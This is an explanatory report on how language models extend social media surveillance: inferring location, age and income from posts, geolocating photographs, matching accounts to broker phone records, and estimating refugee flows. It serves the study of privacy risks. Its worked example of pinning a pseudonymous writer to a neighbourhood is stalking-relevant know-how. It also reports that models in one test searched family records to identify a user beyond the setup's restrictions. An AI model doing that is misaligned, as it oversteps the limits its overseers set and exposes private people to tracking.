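# Surveillance risks of using language models to mine social media for population movements and criminal activity

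## How social media monitoring works and what language models change

Social media monitoring is the systematic collection and analysis of people's posts, profiles and connections, usually by software. A public profile can hold a name, a biography, photographs, a list of friends and the events someone plans to attend, and much of it stays readable long after its owner has forgotten it. Governments have taken an interest since at least 2009, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued half a dozen US agencies because they would not disclose their policies on using social networks in investigations (EFF, *Social media monitoring*).

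For years, software could gather posts far faster than people could read them. Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, have changed that. Developers train them on very large amounts of text, and the models can then read, classify, summarise and reason about new text when a user asks in ordinary language.

Governments, aid agencies, companies and individuals all have reasons to monitor social media. Police forces look for evidence of crimes and signs of upcoming protests. Border agencies screen travellers, and a policy from the first Trump administration required nearly all US visa applicants, some 15 million people a year, to disclose their account names, according to Just Security's *Advances in AI Increase Risks of Government Social Media Monitoring*. Intelligence services collect foreign communications in bulk and, in doing so, also collect vast volumes of Americans'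 messages, as Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* describes. Aid agencies hope to find early signs of where displaced people are heading. Companies sometimes search their own workers' posts, and advertisers want to know what customers are talking about. Private individuals, including journalists, suspicious employers and stalkers, usually want to know about one person.

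### The monitoring chain

Social media monitoring involves roughly the same steps whoever does it: collecting posts, filtering them, extracting facts, linking accounts to one another or to people, writing a report, and acting on it. *U.S. Postal Inspection Service's Online Analytical Support Activities* (2022), an audit by the USPS Office of Inspector General, describes these steps unusually clearly. The Postal Inspection Service, the law enforcement arm of the post office, set up an online unit called the Internet Covert Operations Program (iCOP) in 2018. At the time of the audit, the unit had eight analysts, six of them contractors.

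Software can continuously copy posts from open pages, or an officer can browse by hand, sometimes from a fake account. Police in Memphis used a fake Facebook profile to befriend Black Lives Matter activists and gather information from them. Filtering then narrows the collected posts to those worth reviewing. iCOP had a tool that constantly scanned open websites, including social media and message platforms, for words on preset lists.

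Someone then has to read the remaining posts and record who is speaking, what they expect to happen, where and when. Linking attaches those facts to a person. iCOP's analysts could search social media for information about an individual, call up detailed background records, and run a photograph of an unknown suspect through facial recognition. This step can easily go wrong. EFF points out that officers cannot always tell whose account they are looking at, and that agencies working with data-mining companies risk filling their databases with unverified material.

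The report might be a long analysis of one online name, a quick update during an emergency, or a general bulletin about an event. A postal inspector who had asked for it could then open or continue an investigation. In a letter to the inspector general, the House Oversight Committee (2021) described press accounts of iCOP analysts looking for "inflammatory" posts and sharing details of the posts and the people who wrote them with other federal agencies. The inspection service had confirmed this practice to committee staff.

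A mistake early in this chain is hard to catch later. When iCOP's analysts searched on their own initiative, they kept only what went into the final report, so a later reader could not review what they had left out.

### Keyword tools and what they missed

Before language models, most automated filtering used keyword search. An analyst listed words or hashtags, and the software flagged every post that contained one. Better versions looked for several words close together, or for synonyms, according to Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) who wrote about surveillance when ChatGPT was new.

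iCOP's lists show how much depends on the choice of words. Between February 19 and April 21, 2021, one of its ten search profiles contained terms such as "protest," "attack" and "destroy" and nothing at all about mail, postal crime or postal buildings. The program manager told auditors that the omission was deliberate: the unit wanted to catch threats broadly and then check each for a postal connection. The auditors concluded that these searches exceeded the service's legal authority. They also read 70 iCOP reports on threats unrelated to a specific investigation and found 18 that named no postal connection, 17 of them about protests. Managers answered that all 18 concerned the safety of officers, employees or facilities.

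The audit found that the other 52 reports did identify a postal connection, such as a threat to the Postmaster General. More than half of the unit's 1,745 assignments over two and a half years dealt with narcotics in the mail or mail theft. Most of iCOP's work was ordinary police support. The problems arose when analysts had no suspect and used a word list to find one.

Los Angeles police monitored social media with a similar list, which EFF reports included "protester," "BLM," and the names of Sandra Bland and Tamir Rice, two Black Americans whose deaths had set off protests. Such a list will find mourners and organisers as readily as rioters, because a word alone doesn't show who is speaking, to whom, or whether they mean it.

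Human readers do not always correct misreadings. In 2012 a 26-year-old British man, Leigh Van Bryan, tweeted before a holiday in Los Angeles that he was going to "destroy" America, British slang for partying. He also tweeted about digging up Marilyn Monroe, a line from the cartoon *Family Guy*. Homeland Security officers detained him and a friend on arrival, held them in jail for 12 hours and refused them entry. According to Stanley, agents searched their suitcases for shovels.

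Keyword tools also miss anything that doesn't contain a listed word, and people who know or guess the list can avoid those words. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Spying*, calls China's word-based censorship of social media "coarse and easy to bypass." In *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, the podcaster Patrick McKenzie says prosecutors had the same difficulty with seized documents. They searched for the names of crimes, the names of investigating agencies and swear words, then read the paragraphs around each hit, so an executive who confessed in unusual language had a fair chance of escaping notice.

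Two US government reviews cited by Just Security found little benefit from broad social media monitoring. In 2021, lawyers at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reviewed the work of agents who had searched social media for emerging threats and concluded that it had yielded "information of limited value." A 2016 DHS brief on vetting refugees reported that applicants' accounts gave no clear link to national security concerns, even for those whom other checks had flagged as possible threats. Both reviews assessed older tools and the people using them. A language model might find more in the same posts, or the posts might contain little useful information.

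### What a language model adds at each step

Language models change collection less than the other stages of monitoring, because software could already copy posts in bulk. The main difference is that more material becomes searchable. Transcribing a podcast now costs almost nothing, so a search can find remarks made late in a long recording, which the speaker could once safely assume nobody would look for.

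Language models change filtering a great deal because the analyst can describe the target in a sentence instead of using a word list. Stanley gave ChatGPT a list of statements, with no labelled examples of suspicious ones, and told it to rate how suspicious each was from 1 to 10. It returned a table of scores. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, which means sorting texts into categories by describing the categories to a model. Stanley also had ChatGPT rate published letters to the editor by how warmly the writers spoke of Edward Snowden, the contractor who exposed National Security Agency (NSA) programs in 2013, and found it quite accurate.

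A model can also recognize what a message is about when the message doesn't say so directly. Garrison Lovely, the journalist on McKenzie's podcast, mentions that GPT-4, released in 2023, went through the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron and picked out people discussing fraud through a Cookie Monster analogy. Foreign languages are no longer much of an obstacle either. Intelligence agencies used to have far more intercepted text than their translators could read. McKenzie thinks a model is now thoroughly adequate for deciding whether a message concerns a plot or flowers for somebody's mother, and that only the most interesting fraction needs a human translator.

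A system that interprets posts better may not raise fewer false alarms. Stanley gives the example of a farmer who uses the words "fertilizer" and "truck." A keyword scanner would probably ignore them, but a language model may connect them to truck bombs and flag the farmer. When Stanley tested ChatGPT, it treated sarcasm and references to fiction as highly suspicious. Current models interpret context much better than that one did, but further improvement won't necessarily prevent false alarms like the farmer's, because they result from associations the model has learned.

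Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains that analysts used to have to sort information into categories such as name and telephone number before software could extract facts from it, whereas a language model can process reports, transcripts and posts as they are. Models can also infer things the writer never stated, which researchers call attribute inference. Studies have shown that models can infer people's location, income, sex and age from their posts, and can identify a writer's native language, which MIT Technology Review's *How LLMs could supercharge mass surveillance in the US* (2026) describes as hard for non-experts.

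Older linking software looked for a shared identifier, such as the same phone number in two databases. A language model can compare the topics and writing style of two accounts, and researchers have used models to match pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles.

At the reporting step, a model can condense thousands of posts into a profile of one person, or sort millions of conversations by topic. Even a broad request can work. Patrick McKenzie asked a model for every controversial thing he had ever said on the internet, and it found a 2003 interview with a student newspaper that he had forgotten giving. An analyst can also start from a trait and ask who in a collection shares it, for instance who is likely to attend a protest against immigration raids.

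A person usually still decides what to do with the answer, and a fluent, well-reasoned summary may be harder to doubt than a highlighted word. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output as correct. According to an article in Just Security, an analyst also has more reason to fear blame for ignoring a warning that proves true than for acting on one that proves false. The same article cites a study in which five language models overestimated their chance of being right by 20 to 60 percent. The size of the overestimate will vary by model, but the analyst's incentives are the same whichever model the agency buys. The resulting decision can lead to a refused visa, a place on a watchlist, or a visit from an officer.

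### Practical obscurity

Most people who post in public have never hidden anything, yet few strangers know much about them. Legal scholars call this practical obscurity. The information is safe in practice because finding and interpreting it takes more effort than anyone will make. A commenter under the forum essay *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* describes using openly available information to find someone within an hour. In a student game, each player had to "kill" an assigned target, for example by poking them with a stick marked "knife." The commenter received a name at nine in the morning, saw on the target's Facebook page what she was studying, looked up the timetable and caught her leaving a lecture at ten.

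The argument that language models threaten this protection is that they reduce the human effort monitoring requires. Schneier, a security technologist, distinguishes surveillance, which records where people went and whom they called, from spying, which captures what they said. Phones, payment cards and cheap storage made surveillance a mass activity years ago. Spying stayed small because people had to listen to conversations and make sense of them, and AI removes that limit. Spying in East Germany took so many people that one percent of the population served as informants, in addition to the full-time staff of the Stasi, the secret police, according to Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a personal essay by an OpenAI researcher. That workforce was expensive, and its members could leak information or refuse an order. The essay raises the concern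 that software would not leak or refuse.

Much existing law may also depend implicitly on the limit to how much people can read. American banks send the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network about 4 million reports of suspicious activity a year, and McKenzie estimates that nobody reads 99.99 percent of them. He suspects that people tolerate the database partly because the government could manage only about a hundred complex prosecutions a year when Congress and regulators built the system. Language models could let the government go through every report under the existing rules.

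A contrary view is that most of this is old data analysis under a new name. Well before language models, intelligence agencies used platforms such as Palantir's Gotham to combine location records, browsing histories, financial transactions and social media posts, and could reconstruct a person's daily routine from them. Vendors have long labeled keyword-based products "AI." Nico Dekens of ShadowDragon, a company that sells intelligence software, told MIT Technology Review that the models are "doing what a competent investigator would do." If this view is right, the debate should focus on the data that agencies may collect and buy, since their choice of software matters little.

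That view seems right about data that comes in tables, such as a list of phone locations, which can be dangerous without a language model. It is less convincing about posts, which are mostly free text that earlier software could search but not interpret. Dekens's comparison also leaves out how many people can be investigated. A competent investigator works on a few people at a time, so even an agency with a thousand investigators has to choose whom to look at, and that limit was a large part of people's protection from surveillance.

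Some people defend making social media posts cheaper to read, since obscurity protects people planning harm along with everyone else. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* argues that technology is also making it easier for attackers to do a lot of damage, so catching them beforehand matters more. It expects that concern about terrorism will probably drive adoption whatever privacy advocates say, and suggests using some of the new capacity to monitor the officials who run the systems.

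### Measuring accuracy

Whether a monitoring system catches dangerous people or mostly bothers harmless ones depends on a few quantities. Precision is the share of the system's positive results that are correct. Recall is the share of true cases that it finds. A false positive is a post or person that it wrongly flags or matches. The base rate is how common the thing searched for is in the population searched.

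Suppose an agency monitors 100,000 accounts, and 100 of them belong to people planning violence, a base rate of 0.1 percent. Its model flags 90 of the 100, so recall is 90 percent. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 99,900 accounts, which comes to 999 false positives. Analysts receive a list of 1,089 accounts, of which 90 belong to people planning violence. Precision is therefore about 8 percent, even though the model classified 99 percent of the harmless accounts correctly.

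If the agency buys a model that makes a tenth as many false accusations per account and, because automated reading now costs little, runs it on 10 million accounts with the same base rate and recall, the model finds 9,000 of 10,000 real planners and wrongly flags 9,990 people. Precision rises to 47 percent, a large improvement, but the number of innocent people under suspicion grows tenfold. Stanley expected something like this when he warned that the biggest harm might come from the growth in monitoring, however clever the models became. An official responsible for preventing attacks would cite the 9,000 planners found as a reason to accept that growth.

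Published accuracy figures can fail to reflect the base rate. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* describes a 2018 experiment in which a neural network guessed from dating-site photographs whether people were gay or straight. It was right about 80 percent of the time, against 60 percent for human judges. The test used equal numbers of gay and straight faces, so random guessing would have scored 50 percent. In the general population, answering "straight" every time would score well above 60 percent. The agency's first model would also do very well on a balanced test. Given 100 planners and 100 harmless accounts, it would flag 90 planners and one harmless account, for a precision of 99 percent.

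## Working out where a person is from their posts

Geolocation means using content to estimate where a person is or where a photograph was taken, without attached location data. It is one kind of attribute inference, which means deducing facts that a writer never stated. *Not in My Backyard* (2025) found coordinates on fewer than 1 percent of a sample of 2025 posts from X. The study could still assign a location to about 80 percent of the users by checking their profiles, then the places they tagged or mentioned, then their friends' locations. The 80 percent includes every user who was assigned a location, and some of those locations will be wrong.

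There are good reasons to locate people from their posts. *Semi-supervised User Geolocation via Graph Convolutional Networks* (Rahimi, Cohn and Baldwin, 2018) mentions public health monitoring and emergency awareness. Police may also need to find someone who has posted a threat, but a stalker can use the same methods.

Before language models, researchers trained programs on posts by users whose locations they knew, and the programs learned which words were common in each place. In *A Neural Model for User Geolocation and Lexical Dialectology*, Rahimi, Cohn and Baldwin (2017) found that the words their system placed closest to Philadelphia included "septa," the city's transit authority, and "jawn," local slang for almost any object. Chicago had "cta," and New York had "mta" and "mets." The system ignored the order of words in a person's tweets, so it could hardly distinguish "I live in Boston"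 from "I would never live in Boston."

### How a model locates a writer

A language model has much local knowledge from its general training, and it can use the whole sentence as context. The easiest clues are places that the writer names, such as a bar, a dormitory, a street or a zip code. But a named place isn't always where the writer lives. *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* (2026) points out that one post may mention several places, some of them origins, destinations or points of comparison. The model has to judge each place's role from the wording.

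Slang or a passing mention of a transit line, local team or radio station can also suggest a region that the writer never names. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains about always getting stuck at one intersection, waiting for a "hook turn." GPT-4 placed the commuter in Melbourne, where drivers at some intersections make hook turns, turning right from the left-hand lane.

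Most clues fit many places, so the model has to combine them. Suppose a pseudonymous account, one run under a name that does not reveal its owner, has posted these four messages (invented for this example):

- "Trolley sat in the tunnel for twenty minutes. Late again."
- "Whoever left this jawn on my porch, thank you."
- "Bus to Baltimore tonight for my cousin's wedding, back Sunday."
- "Out of eggs, so I walked to the farmers' market in the park in my slippers."

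Baltimore is the only city named in these posts, so a search for city names would place the writer there. A language model can infer from "back Sunday" that Baltimore is a trip. Trolleys run through tunnels in only a few American cities, including Boston, San Francisco and Philadelphia, and "jawn" points strongly to Philadelphia. The bus is also consistent with Philadelphia, since Baltimore is about two hours away by road. The slippers suggest that the park is close to home.

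If the model has a search tool, it can check and refine this guess. It might look for Philadelphia parks that have a farmers' market and are near a trolley line. Clark Park, in the west of the city, fits, so the model would probably answer with the streets around it, even though no post named a neighbourhood. The answer could still be wrong. The writer may have grown up in Philadelphia, moved to Boston and kept the slang, and Boston also has trolleys and farmers' markets.

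Looking for more evidence does not reliably expose a mistake like that. In *GeoAgent* (2026), models played a street-view guessing game in which they could turn around and move along the road. In the rounds they got wrong, exploring further hardly brought their guesses closer to the right place, which the study attributes to confirmation bias. *LocationAgent* (2026) makes verification a separate part of the system. The model plans how to locate a photograph, and search tools supply evidence it would otherwise have to remember. The system located more than half of its test photographs correctly by a strict standard.

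### Attribute inference on Reddit

Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich published the first broad study of attribute inference with language models. They took 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, and spent about 112 hours labelling them by hand with whatever they could work out about eight attributes, including location, age, sex and income. They then gave the comments to nine models. GPT-4's first answer matched the human label 85.5 percent of the time across all attributes, and one of its first three answers matched 95.2 percent of the time. Its first answer matched 86.2 percent of the time for location and 62.5 percent for income, the hardest attribute. The researchers estimated that the models cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers and worked 240 times faster.

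The people had two advantages in this comparison. They could see which forum a comment came from, which can be a strong clue to location if the forum is about Houston, for example, and they could use a search engine for the difficult cases. GPT-4 scored 84 percent without searching, on labels that often required a person to look something up.

The 85 percent figure covers only facts that a human reader had inferred with reasonable confidence, so it does not mean that a model can profile 85 percent of Reddit users. The comments also came from 381 forums where people were likely to reveal personal facts. Even there, the readers produced only 251 location labels for 520 profiles. The users never confirmed the readers' labels, so a model's answer counted as correct if it made the same mistake as the reader.

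A later paper, *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), checked some inferences against public information. Its system, AutoProfiler, divides the work among four model agents, which plan, collect posts, extract facts and resolve contradictions. The researchers tested it on Twitter accounts of public figures, academics and doctoral students. Between 82 and 91 percent of the inferred attributes were judged correct, depending on the model and the group. The researchers checked the results for academics and students themselves, but for public figures they relied on GPT-4's knowledge of the person, which is a weaker test. AutoProfiler took about 30 seconds per profile, against roughly an hour for a person, and cost about a fiftieth as much.

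Du and colleagues also ran AutoProfiler on synthetic profiles, for which the correct answers are known. It identified 81 to 93 percent of locations correctly, depending on the model. A conventional tool that looks for explicit statements of personal details got 29.5 percent right.

AutoProfiler's division of labour may not matter much. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) tested three methods with the same underlying model and the same kind of synthetic profiles. Staab and colleagues' method, which puts all of a person's posts into one request, scored 88.7 percent across attributes, and AutoProfiler scored 88.3. On real Reddit histories, where they tested only age and sex, AutoProfiler failed to finish for almost a third of the users.

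Khan and colleagues' own system was slightly less accurate on the synthetic profiles, but it traces each guess to particular posts. On the real histories, the posts it cited made up a median of about 3 percent of what a person had written. Given only those posts, a model still got the attribute right 52 percent of the time, compared with 7.5 percent for an equal number of random posts from the same person. Someone who is careful in nearly every post can therefore still reveal the attribute. Removing place names doesn't solve the problem either. In Staab and colleagues' study, GPT-4 still got about 55 percent of locations right after a standard anonymiser had removed them.

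### How close the estimates come

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports a test that measured the distance in kilometres between a model's estimate and the person's home, which an accuracy score does not show. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used GeoText, a public collection of geotagged tweets that 9,475 users in the United States sent in 2010. Its researchers hid the coordinates, gave six models a search tool and one week of each user's posts, and asked them to work out where the user lived. The researchers defined home as the centre of the small cluster of points from which a user had sent the most messages, and kept the 1,697 test users who had such a cluster.

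The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a median error of 20.1 km, so half of its estimates fell within that distance of the user's home. The weakest, Claude Sonnet 5, had a median error of 31.3 km. Always answering "New York City," where many of the users lived, would have given a median error of 727 km. Two Chinese open-weight models did about as well as Sonnet, with median errors of 26.4 km for Kimi K3 and 31.0 km for GLM 5.2. Their parameters are published, so anyone can run them without the developer's supervision. If the Claude models refused every such request, someone could switch to one of these and lose little accuracy.

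GeoText has been public since 2010, so the models might have seen the answers in training. To check, Anthropic gave them only the pseudonyms of 185 other users and asked where those people lived. The median errors ranged from 800 to 2,000 km, worse than the 677 km from guessing New York for everyone in this group. A monitor also blocked any search that contained a pseudonym or a word-for-word stretch of a post, and the search logs showed no attempt to retrieve the collection. These checks make it unlikely that the models were looking up or recalling a list of users. The checks would not detect whether a model recognised the text of a tweet, but that seems unlikely to explain much of the result.

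An error of 20 km usually means that the model found the right metropolitan area. In New York, a point 20 km from someone's home may be in another borough or in New Jersey. For 135 users, or 8 percent, at least one of the six models reliably came within 1 km. Anthropic looked at how this had happened:

- 95 of the 135 had named places such as dormitories, venues, streets or zip codes.
- 17 gave themselves away through dialect, slang, broadcasters, transit lines, local events or sports teams.
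- 23 were mostly lucky guesses, where the model had named a city centre and the user happened to live near it.

Without the lucky guesses, the share falls to 6.6 percent. Because the count pools the successes of six models, one model alone would probably find fewer. Only 1 percent of all users revealed their neighbourhood through how and what they wrote, without stating a place. But that came from a single week of posts, and 1 percent of a million accounts would be 10,000 people. An analyst without the true coordinates would still need to work out which answers to trust.

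Older programs did much worse on GeoText when they used text alone. Rahimi and colleagues' 2017 system had a median error of 380 to 389 km. Programs that also used the network of who mentioned whom reached 32 to 79 km, according to a comparison the same researchers published a year later. The best language models, using one person's posts and a search engine, therefore got closer than older programs that also had the person's contacts. The results aren't directly comparable, because the earlier studies used a person's first geotagged tweet as the home location and included people without a clear home cluster, which made their task harder. These differences probably explain only part of the gap between 380 km and 20 km.

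Anthropic suspects that its results understate what the models can do, because its setup limited searches, restricted attempts to identify users and did not let the models build up a file on a user over several rounds. The models often tried to identify people anyway. Two models searched family records for a grandmother's surname that one user had mentioned in a memorial post. They found the family's metropolitan area, but their guesses were 87 to 95 km from the user's home. On the other hand, everyone in GeoText had chosen to share coordinates, and people who do that may also share other details more freely.

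### Photographs

Anthropic also gave models 6,000 photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, without metadata, image search or other tools. The differences between models were much larger than with text:

| Model | Text, median error | Photographs, median error | Photographs placed within 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 20.1 km | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 20.9 km | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
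| Claude Opus 5 | 21.7 km | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 26.4 km | 385 km | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.3 km | 384 km | 9.9% |

Anthropic attributes the Mythos models' lead to better vision and more knowledge of the world. For example, Mythos 5 correctly located a photograph of the Stag's Head, a pub in Cape Town. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 were misled by a better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand. Sonnet answered Wellington, and Opus, after some confusion, answered Melbourne.

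Anthropic says its best models are approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photographs. It had no human results for its own pictures, so it used results from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess where a Street View scene is. Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023) had collected these results in *PIGEON*. Anthropic reports a median error of 151 km for players in the top division, 174 km in the next and 1,714 km among the more casual players of the Gold division.

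This comparison is weak because the players and the model were given different pictures. The players could turn and move, so they had more information than a model with a single photograph. But Street View contains long stretches of empty road, whereas people tend to photograph things that stand out, and Anthropic had removed pictures that nobody could place. The first difference helped the players and the others helped the model, and it's hard to know which mattered more.

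*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on Street View itself, including 42 rounds from the game's world finals. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned an average score equivalent to an error of 207 km, while the better finalist in each round averaged 70 km. Making the model stay in one spot improved its score to the equivalent of about 110 km, still behind the finalists. This comparison is imperfect too. Players had one minute and a map to click on, while models had up to 40 steps and no map, and counting only the better of two human guesses favors the humans. The paper did not test the Mythos models, so its result does not contradict Anthropic's claim, but it is a reason to doubt it.

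Software built specifically for the game has outperformed people for some time. PIGEON, which Haas and colleagues trained on Street View images, beat one of the world's leading professionals in all six games they played. More recently, general-purpose models, which anyone can use without training a system, have come close to this level.

For most surveillance, non-experts are a better comparison than champions, because the person looking for someone is rarely an expert. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 photographs in California, many of them staged to resemble what people post, and showed them to models and to 268 non-experts. The non-experts had a median error of 37 km. GPT-5's was 4.35 km, but that covers only the 78 percent of photographs for which it gave a usable answer. A fairer comparison counts all the photographs. GPT-5 placed 17.4 percent of them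 within 564 metres, the radius within which California law treats a location as precise, and the non-experts placed 6 percent. The models relied on architecture, vegetation, street signs, licence plates and even rubbish bins.

Results from Street View may understate the risk to ordinary social media users. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, compared 25 models on four collections of images. The models did poorly on generic street scenes but reached 61 percent accuracy on pictures resembling social media content. Posted photographs also usually come with text. Wang, Shao and Kim (2025), in *AI Knows Where You Are*, added captions to Korean street views and found that revealing ones improved accuracy substantially, and that the type of input affected accuracy more than model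 size did.

Wang and colleagues found that models' guesses leaned towards core cities. Rahimi and colleagues found a similar bias in 2018 in their older text-based system, which did worse in thinly populated areas and tended to place people from neighbouring states in California or New York. If current models share this tendency with text, someone in a small town is more likely to stay hidden, and investigators looking for that person are more likely to end up in the wrong city.

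### From a home to a movement track

A home location is a single point that may stay correct for years, while a movement track is a series of places with times attached. Luo and colleagues make a related distinction between a portrait taken in a public place, which can reveal where someone is at that moment, and a picture of a house, which reveals where someone can be found again. The danger from the portrait mostly passes when the person leaves. The models they tested were less accurate on pictures of homes than on portraits in public places.

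None of the text tests described above measured movement. GeoText's coordinates contain partial tracks, but Anthropic reduced them to one home location per user. Estimating where a particular post came from is a separate task, as *Geo-Semantic-Parsing* (2025) explains in its review of earlier methods. One of those methods predicted where a Twitter user had last posted from, using earlier geotags from the user and their contacts.

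Timestamps are the simplest information to add. If the writer near Clark Park complains about the trolley at ten to nine on several weekdays, an analyst can infer a commute and roughly when it happens. The date on the wedding post puts the writer in Baltimore on a particular weekend. The resulting track has large gaps. It also contains errors, because a timestamp records when someone posted, and people often write about a place after they have left it.

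Phone location records can fill the gaps that posts leave. Data brokers, which collect and sell personal data, offer records of where a device was throughout the day, often under an identification number instead of a name. Posts can help an analyst find the right device. Knowing a person's home only to within 20 km would leave far too many candidates in a large city, but few phones will have been near Clark Park most nights and in Baltimore on that one weekend. After making the match, the analyst no longer needs the posts, because the phone record shows the person's movements. Anthropic observes that much of the data useful for targeting people is free or cheap to buy. Its test did not include phone records, so its error figures do not measure how often such a match would succeed.

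A detailed record of someone's movements can also help predict where they will go next. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Next Location Predictors* (2024) gave models a list of places a person had visited and asked for the next one, without training the models on the task. The best performer, Llama 3 70B, had the right place among its five guesses 34 percent of the time in both New York and Tokyo. At that rate, an investigator who could watch all five places would still miss the person about two times out of three, though newer models may do better.

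## Estimating the movements of whole groups

An aid agency deciding how many tents to send needs only a good total, whereas an investigator looking for one person needs the right answer about that person. The total can be close even if many of the guesses behind it are wrong, as long as the errors roughly cancel out. Sampling bias is a harder problem, because the people who post on social media are rarely a fair sample of the people who move.

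Aid agencies routinely work with rough estimates of how groups will move. *Predictive modeling of movements of refugees and internally displaced people* (Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz, 2022) explains that field offices request budgets and supplies for people who have not arrived yet. Official figures often come too late to help. *Measuring Global Migration Flows using Online Data* (Chi, Abel and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 45 governments provide data on migration, and even some wealthy countries' figures appear after a three-year delay.

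Social media can be much faster. Five weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, researchers could estimate from Facebook's advertising figures how refugees were spreading across the European Union. In *The potential of Facebook advertising data for understanding flows of people*, Minora, Bosco and colleagues (2022) estimated that Poland received 33 percent of the increase, Germany 17 percent and Czechia 15 percent. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, was counting people as they crossed into neighbouring countries but couldn't follow them further, because most EU countries have few checks at the borders between them.

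### Turning posts into a count

The platform provides advertising figures already counted, but someone who has only the posts must work out the count from what people wrote. An invented post from the days after an earthquake might read, "Got out of Antakya last night with the kids, at my brother's in Mersin now."

A system first has to pick this post out of the millions that merely mention the earthquake. It then extracts an origin (Antakya), a destination (Mersin), a time (the night before the post) and a number of people (at least three). It looks up both names in a list of places with coordinates, since "Mersin" may mean the city or the province around it. Then it removes duplicates, because strangers may have reposted the message and the brother may have written about the same arrival.

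Older systems did something similar with news reports. The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre, which counts people forced to move within their own countries, built a tool called IDETECT. It collected news articles about displacement and extracted the cause, place, date and number of people (Poletto, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, *Developing Annotated Resources for Internal Displacement Monitoring*). Staff checked most of the output by hand because the dates, places and numbers were often wrong.

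People find this difficult too. Poletto and colleagues asked experts to mark up the same articles and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The experts scored 0.72 for the cause of the displacement, 0.52 for the number of people, 0.33 for the date and 0.30 for the place people had left. These scores come from only 19 articles, but disagreement is plausible because displacement is reported in different ways. Some articles give the number of people, while others give the number of households or destroyed houses. Some figures cover everyone who left during a week, while others cover everyone still away from home on a given day, and a system that adds the two will count many people twice.

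Early work on social media relied on word lists. *Identifying Meaningful Indirect Indicators of Migration for Different Conflicts* (Singh, Donato and colleagues, 2020) describes a project that predicted movements in Iraq partly from how much people discussed subjects such as violence. Arabic posts predicted movement better than English ones. To extend the method to Venezuela, the researchers had to assemble about 815 Spanish and 850 Portuguese words, largely by hand. A language model needs no word list, which removes much of that labour.

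Language models also find more of the places mentioned in posts than older tools do. *Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts* (Hameed, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on tweets about disasters. Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, found 92 percent of the place names when given no examples, and 78 percent of the names it returned were correct. The best older tool found fewer of the place names, 78 percent, but 85 percent of those it returned were correct. Llama's figure for correct names was 66 percent before the researchers added a simple check that removed names the model had invented or counted too often.

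It is harder to tell which of the places named in a post matter. A tweet about the 2018 fire in the Greek town of Mati might also carry hashtags for Athens and Greece. Hameed and colleagues trained a smaller Llama model to pick out only the places a disaster had hit. In a test on an earthquake in Pakistan that was not in its training data, the model found half of the affected places, and 62 percent of its answers were correct. Their data left out posts about evacuation and displacement. Such posts are probably harder still, because the model must also distinguish the place people left from the place they went to.

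A model can identify a place correctly but link it to the wrong event. *From UNDRR Reports to Event Records* (2026) describes this problem in UN disaster documents, which mix past disasters with hypothetical ones and may carry a publication date unrelated to the event. Its system requires evidence linking each detail to a specific disaster. Social media posts need the same check, because someone who writes on an earthquake's anniversary about having fled Antakya should not be counted as newly displaced.

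### The 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye

On February 6, 2023, two earthquakes struck southern Türkiye and northern Syria nine hours apart and killed more than 60,000 people. *AI-Driven Disaster Response and Displacement Monitoring* (Al-Emadi, Imran and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team in Qatar worked with the United Nations Development Programme to map what survivors in Türkiye needed. Within a month, the team had processed more than 94 million tweets and 3.6 million images. It kept the roughly two million tweets and 627,000 images that it could link to a province or district.

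The team used Mistral-NeMo, a multilingual language model, for zero-shot classification of tweets about missing people, shelter and other needs. The researchers then compared the model with keyword matching on 500 randomly chosen tweets:

| Category | Keywords, precision | Keywords, recall | Mistral-NeMo, precision | Mistral-NeMo, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing people | 100% | 2% | 52% | 99% |
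| Shelter requests or offers | 100% | 20% | 73% | 40% |
| General requests for help | 49% | 24% | 55% | 48% |
| All three together | 58% | 13% | 54% | 72% |

Keyword matching missed almost every report of a missing person. The model found nearly all of them, but about half of the tweets it put in that category didn't belong there. That many false reports is acceptable for a rescue team, because checking one takes a few minutes and missing a real report may lead to a death. It would be much harder to justify if police visited people because the model had flagged their tweets.

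These figures are rough, because 500 tweets contain few examples of each category. They also depend on the prompt. When the researchers gave the model a longer prompt describing each category, overall recall fell to 63 percent and precision to 50 percent.

The resulting maps were useful for showing where people were asking for help, but they did not show how many had moved. The team left Syria off these maps because it had too little social media data from there. In separate work on displacement in Syria, the team counted vehicles in satellite images, on the theory that cars leave a city when people do. That method misses people who flee on foot.

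### Correcting for people who don't post

The simplest correction divides the number of accounts by the share of people who would show up in the data:

**estimated people = accounts observed ÷ share of people who would appear**

Suppose a flood drives people out of a town. After removing duplicates, a model finds 400 accounts whose owners say they have moved to the nearest city. If a survey suggests that 8 percent of residents would post about such a move, the estimate is that 400 ÷ 0.08, or 5,000, people moved there.

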